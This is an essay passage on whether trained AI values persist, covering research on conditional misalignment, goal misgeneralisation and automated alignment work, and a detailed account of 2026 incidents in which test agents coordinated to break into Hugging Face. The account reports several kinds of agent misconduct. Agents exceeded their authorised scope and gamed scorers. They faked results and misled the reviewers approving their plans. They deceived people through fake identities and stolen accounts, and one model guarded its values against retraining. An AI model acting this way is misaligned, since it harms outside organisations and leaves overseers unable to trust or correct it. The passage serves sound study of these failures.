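Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 good examples could completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour in place under particular conditions. GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when the question came with a template for writing code. A developer who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation could miss the problem, and customers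 might then encounter it when they use the model for programming.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws, and so is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debate. But when reinforcement learning later taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with the documents only once in 126 times, or less than 1% of the time.

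Documents could still create a new link. When Jose and Stastny wrote other documents describing reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, models that learnt to cheat also began to reason that way about ethics. They conclude that documents at this scale can add an association, but that it is hard to use them to break one already formed in pretraining. If they are right, concern for animals may be harder to instil than it looks. A developer can easily add documents saying that a good assistant cares about pigs, but models are pretrained on ordinary text, which is full of helpful, decent people who cook pork. The evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and a developer with far more text might do better.

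Training can also spread good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the subjects used in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is the best reply to Pachocki's worry that hard objectives will teach a model to think in whatever way achieves them, because it shows that reinforcement learning can also strengthen a value. A developer would still have to ensure that the rest of the training did not give the model a greater reward for ignoring that value.

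### Unfamiliar situations

Even if nothing weakens the value a system learned in training, it may not be the value its developers intended, because a different value can produce the same behaviour during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

Baines and colleagues invented a shipping office in which a model receives a list of voyages and crews and decides which crew gets each voyage. The model could follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, or it could always hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew the charter favoured was always the cheapest, so the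 examples fit both goals. In tests where the goals conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Concern for animals could be ambiguous in the same way. In most conversations about pets, a kind answer also pleases the user, so a model that had learned only to please people could seem to care about animals. The difference would not appear until a user wanted something cruel.

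The experiment also suggests solving this problem by using documents to tell the model how to interpret its later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with documents explaining the principles a model should follow. Models with identical later training adopted different values depending on the principles they had read about, and the method substantially reduced misconduct in tests of AI agents.

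Baines and colleagues tested how much contrary evidence this effect could withstand. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was the cheapest crew but the charter required another. Although the charter model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents, it then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It also became more sensitive to price, choosing the fair crew less often as that crew's price rose. In conversation, it still recited the charter and claimed to prefer following rules over making a profit about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

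Models also followed rules unreliably when the rules appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. Even when every example favoured the charter, the largest model followed such rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to instil a value by describing it, because people can't write examples for situations they haven't imagined.

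The shipping office is a simple setting, most of the results come from a single training run, and large companies may have better methods. But real training data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong motive, and 2% is a small share.

### When the meaning of "living being" changes

A system may also keep a value but no longer know what it applies to. Suppose developers train it to protect living beings, which it understands as animals and plants with bodies. Later it develops a better theory of biology that describes the world in terms of processes. Under this theory, a mouse, a simulation of a mouse's brain and a dish of living mouse neurons differ only by degree. The trained value does not determine which of these the system should protect.

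De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. If its goal refers to things in its old model and it adopts a new one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its new model, so it has to work out what its goal now requires.

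He proposes translating the goal by matching each state in the new model to the states it most resembles in the old one. If *P*(*o* | *n*) is the weight that the match gives to old state *o* for new state *n*, the new state's value is

*U*(*n*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *n*) × *U*(*o*),

summed over all the old states. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The method matched the old right-hand end to the new one, as most people would. It matched the new middle position about half to the old second position and half to the old third. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third position, the new middle would be worth about half as much to it as before, and the new fourth position would have the full value.

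De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models. It has a more basic problem with living beings, because it matches things by how they behave and what the agent can observe. A simulated mouse that behaved exactly like a real one would inherit the mouse's value even if it felt nothing, while the method might match a paralysed mouse in pain to an inert object. Someone who cares about sentience would want the system to value the paralysed mouse and not the simulated one.

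People have kept their values through similar changes. Parents still love their children after learning that children are made of atoms, and de Blanc suggests studying how people manage this. A language model may have an advantage over his agents, because it learns the concept of a living being from people's arguments about difficult cases rather than from a programmer's definition. But people still disagree about embryos, insects and digital minds. A system that accepted correction could ask people about each new case, which would help as long as it could describe the case in terms they understood.

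### Self-change and successors

A system might resist those outside pressures. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an agent judges a proposed new goal by its current goals, so it usually has a reason to refuse it.

The argument applies to an agent that cares about what happens after the change, can foresee the change and can prevent it. Resisting must also do less harm to what the agent cares about than the change would. Under these conditions, an agent would protect its current values, whether it cares about animals or only about its score. Seawell and colleagues note that at least one language model has already acted to protect its concern for animals from retraining.

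For someone who wants good values to last, this looks like an answer to erosion. Whether it is one depends on how likely the values are to be good. Let *p* be the chance that training instilled the right value, *m* the chance that later changes would spoil a right value, and *d* the chance that developers would notice and repair a wrong one. A system that guards its values ends with the right one with probability *p*. One that accepts changes does so with probability

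*p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Guarding is better only if *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*. If training succeeds 80% of the time and developers can repair half of their failures, *m* must exceed 12.5% for guarding to be better. These figures are invented, but they show why better tools for finding and fixing faults strengthen the case for a system that accepts correction. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong value in a very powerful system could cause irreversible harm, the case for keeping the system correctable is stronger.

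An agent that builds a successor has the same reason to pass on its goals, but it may not know how. If each generation has a 95% chance of inheriting a value intact, the value has about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. If each generation has a 99% chance, the value has about a 90% chance of lasting that long. Rapid AI progress would increase the risk of losing the value by fitting more generations into the time people have to check them.

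AI systems could also research how to repair values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misconduct in small models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking, power-seeking and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one in about half an hour on a single chip and shared their results.

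For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had not seen, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

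Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had experience in AI safety research. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck.

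In another experiment, closer to the problem of successors, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released model scored 72%. Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The researchers excluded every case they caught and acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

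The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that much alignment research lacks such measures, so honest agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then trust a successor they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that undid much of the benefit in OpenAI's midtraining experiments. None of the ten failures they studied concerns the treatment of animals, though an agent could try to improve a model's ANIMA score in the same way.

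## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Most evidence so far about trained values comes from tests that researchers designed to reveal misconduct. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a government institute reported misconduct that they had not set out to study. Their agents were taking tests of hacking skill, and some attacked real organisations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to retrieve a piece of data called the flag by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended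 the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

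Agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and some gave orders to others. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

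About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials they had found on the internet and previously unknown flaws in the company's software. By OpenAI's account, they ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

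The attack could not have improved their scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

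Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions.

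### How long people took to notice

The behaviour began in May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed both the access and the messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that staff traced to ExploitGym, but those on call said there was no need to stop the run.

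In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team found signs of a serious break-in and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders handling the problem didn't yet understand that agents had been cooperating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not yet know whose agents they were, and asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, 68 days after the first note, OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its own systems, and the next day it discovered that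 the attackers were its own agents.

OpenAI then quickly stopped the active ExploitGym runs, shut down the work involving that family of research models by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. OpenAI had the same problem as Wiener's ataxia patient. It could still stop its agents, but for two months the people who could have done so did not know they needed to.

Stopping the agents also didn't remove the material they had stored in the shared service. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping one agent is less useful if a later agent can continue its work.

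More monitoring would probably have helped, because the agents often wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI searched the reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI also tested a reviewing model that it already offers to customers and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack.

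Written reasoning may be less helpful next time. Pachocki says newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating what they do write. In July the agents made little effort to alter their reasoning, but they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contain faked results. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two accounts either conflict or refer to different logs. The investigators found fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

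Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

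### Incidents elsewhere

Other companies had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. According to Egan, Meta disclosed in August that one of its agents had hacked into another organisation.

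The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8% of runs, which sounds low, but developers run such tests many times. If each run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one such action in 50 runs would be

1 − (112/122)^50 ≈ 99%.

So an operator can't rely on an agent behaving well in most runs if a single bad run could do serious damage.

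In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This is a better example of control than the July shutdown, since the company acted before customers could use the model. It is less encouraging about values, because Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra earlier that month as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that progress evidently didn't ensure that a later version would be safe to release.

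### Which boundaries held

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined in. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept attacking but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

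Pachocki's claim that the agents kept a boundary against manipulating people has some support. One agent gained the means to send email and asked the other agents whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it. No person was supervising the exchange, and both agents were working with a group that was breaking other rules, so this is good evidence that some trained restraint remained.

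However, the boundary was narrower than Pachocki's description suggests. Wijk and colleagues found agents that disguised malicious changes to Hugging Face's code as harmless tests. Another agent chose to request access to a dataset through a stolen account that looked more established, because this made approval more likely. Such a request would deceive whoever approved it. The agents may have learnt to avoid emailing strangers without learning a general objection to deceiving people.

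In one of AISI's cases, an Anthropic model crossed even the narrower boundary. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it used fake identities to pressure a person who maintains a shared piece of software, and it tried to plant malicious code. Comparing the two cases shows that one developer's agents may lack a value that another's keep under pressure. It can't show whether this was due to the companies' different training methods or the agents' different opportunities.

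The Hugging Face agents showed something like concern for others, but directed it at one another. Some gave up their chance of passing so that the rest could learn how the test worked. One tried a risky experiment at another agent's request, and its run ended permanently. Many of these volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they expected to lose little. But one with a large remaining budget also agreed to end its run after others urged it to. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training in which cooperation between agents was useful. Training had made them helpful to their peers, and they helped one another for a purpose their developers had not intended.

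Instructions also had a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate of attacks fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for its products. Like Brazilek and colleagues' travel agents, the model could act well but often didn't without a reminder. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. A single agent found the credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and others then copied its method.

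### Takeover, task or misconfiguration

Christiano offers the most alarming interpretation, that the attack was an early and incomplete form of takeover. The agents' interest in the scorer fits his account of how training for high scores could lead to takeover. Wijk and colleagues classified the motives of 100 agents and found that 66 also had a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials, as instrumental convergence predicts.

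Other evidence fits this interpretation less well. The agents mostly tried to deceive automated checks, and the investigators found little sign that the agents were hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some reported the loss or waited for access to return. The agents that agreed to end their own runs did the opposite of what a drive for self-preservation would produce, though they did so to help the group.

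Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", called the models amoral rather than evil. He told Egan that they did not know they were cheating and were only trying to complete their goals. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with the agents' restraint about deleting machines. But Goertzel is wrong about what the agents knew, since many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." His account also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their chance of passing. It is more accurate to say that the agents recognised the limits and gave them too little weight.

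Huang blames poor engineering. The impossible tasks, ignored alarms and missing safeguards all support his view, as does the large effect of better instructions. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop (2026). Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why most of those on the message board chose to attack it.

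These interpretations can all be partly true, but they predict different results in further experiments:

- If the main cause was misconfiguration, the same model should stop probing its surroundings when it has solvable tasks and clear limits, including in kinds of work that the developers did not prepare it for.
- If the agents cared only about their tasks, they should stop gathering access once they know that their score is final.
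- If they were moving towards a takeover, some should keep gathering access after that point, hide it from people, or resist when they learn that a shutdown is coming.

Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event, but we can't tell how often agents misbehave without also knowing how often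 they had the chance.

None of these systems surpassed people overall, so the incidents are evidence about a trend but can't settle what a superintelligence would do. The Hugging Face agents made many mistakes. They saw nonexistent patterns in their machines' crashes, impersonated one another by accident, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a plan. A more capable group might have realised that the attack was pointless and submitted the flags on the first day. Or it might have attacked without crashing a shared service or setting off alarms. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems could keep running on computers outside their developers' control, where ending a test or a training run would no longer stop them.
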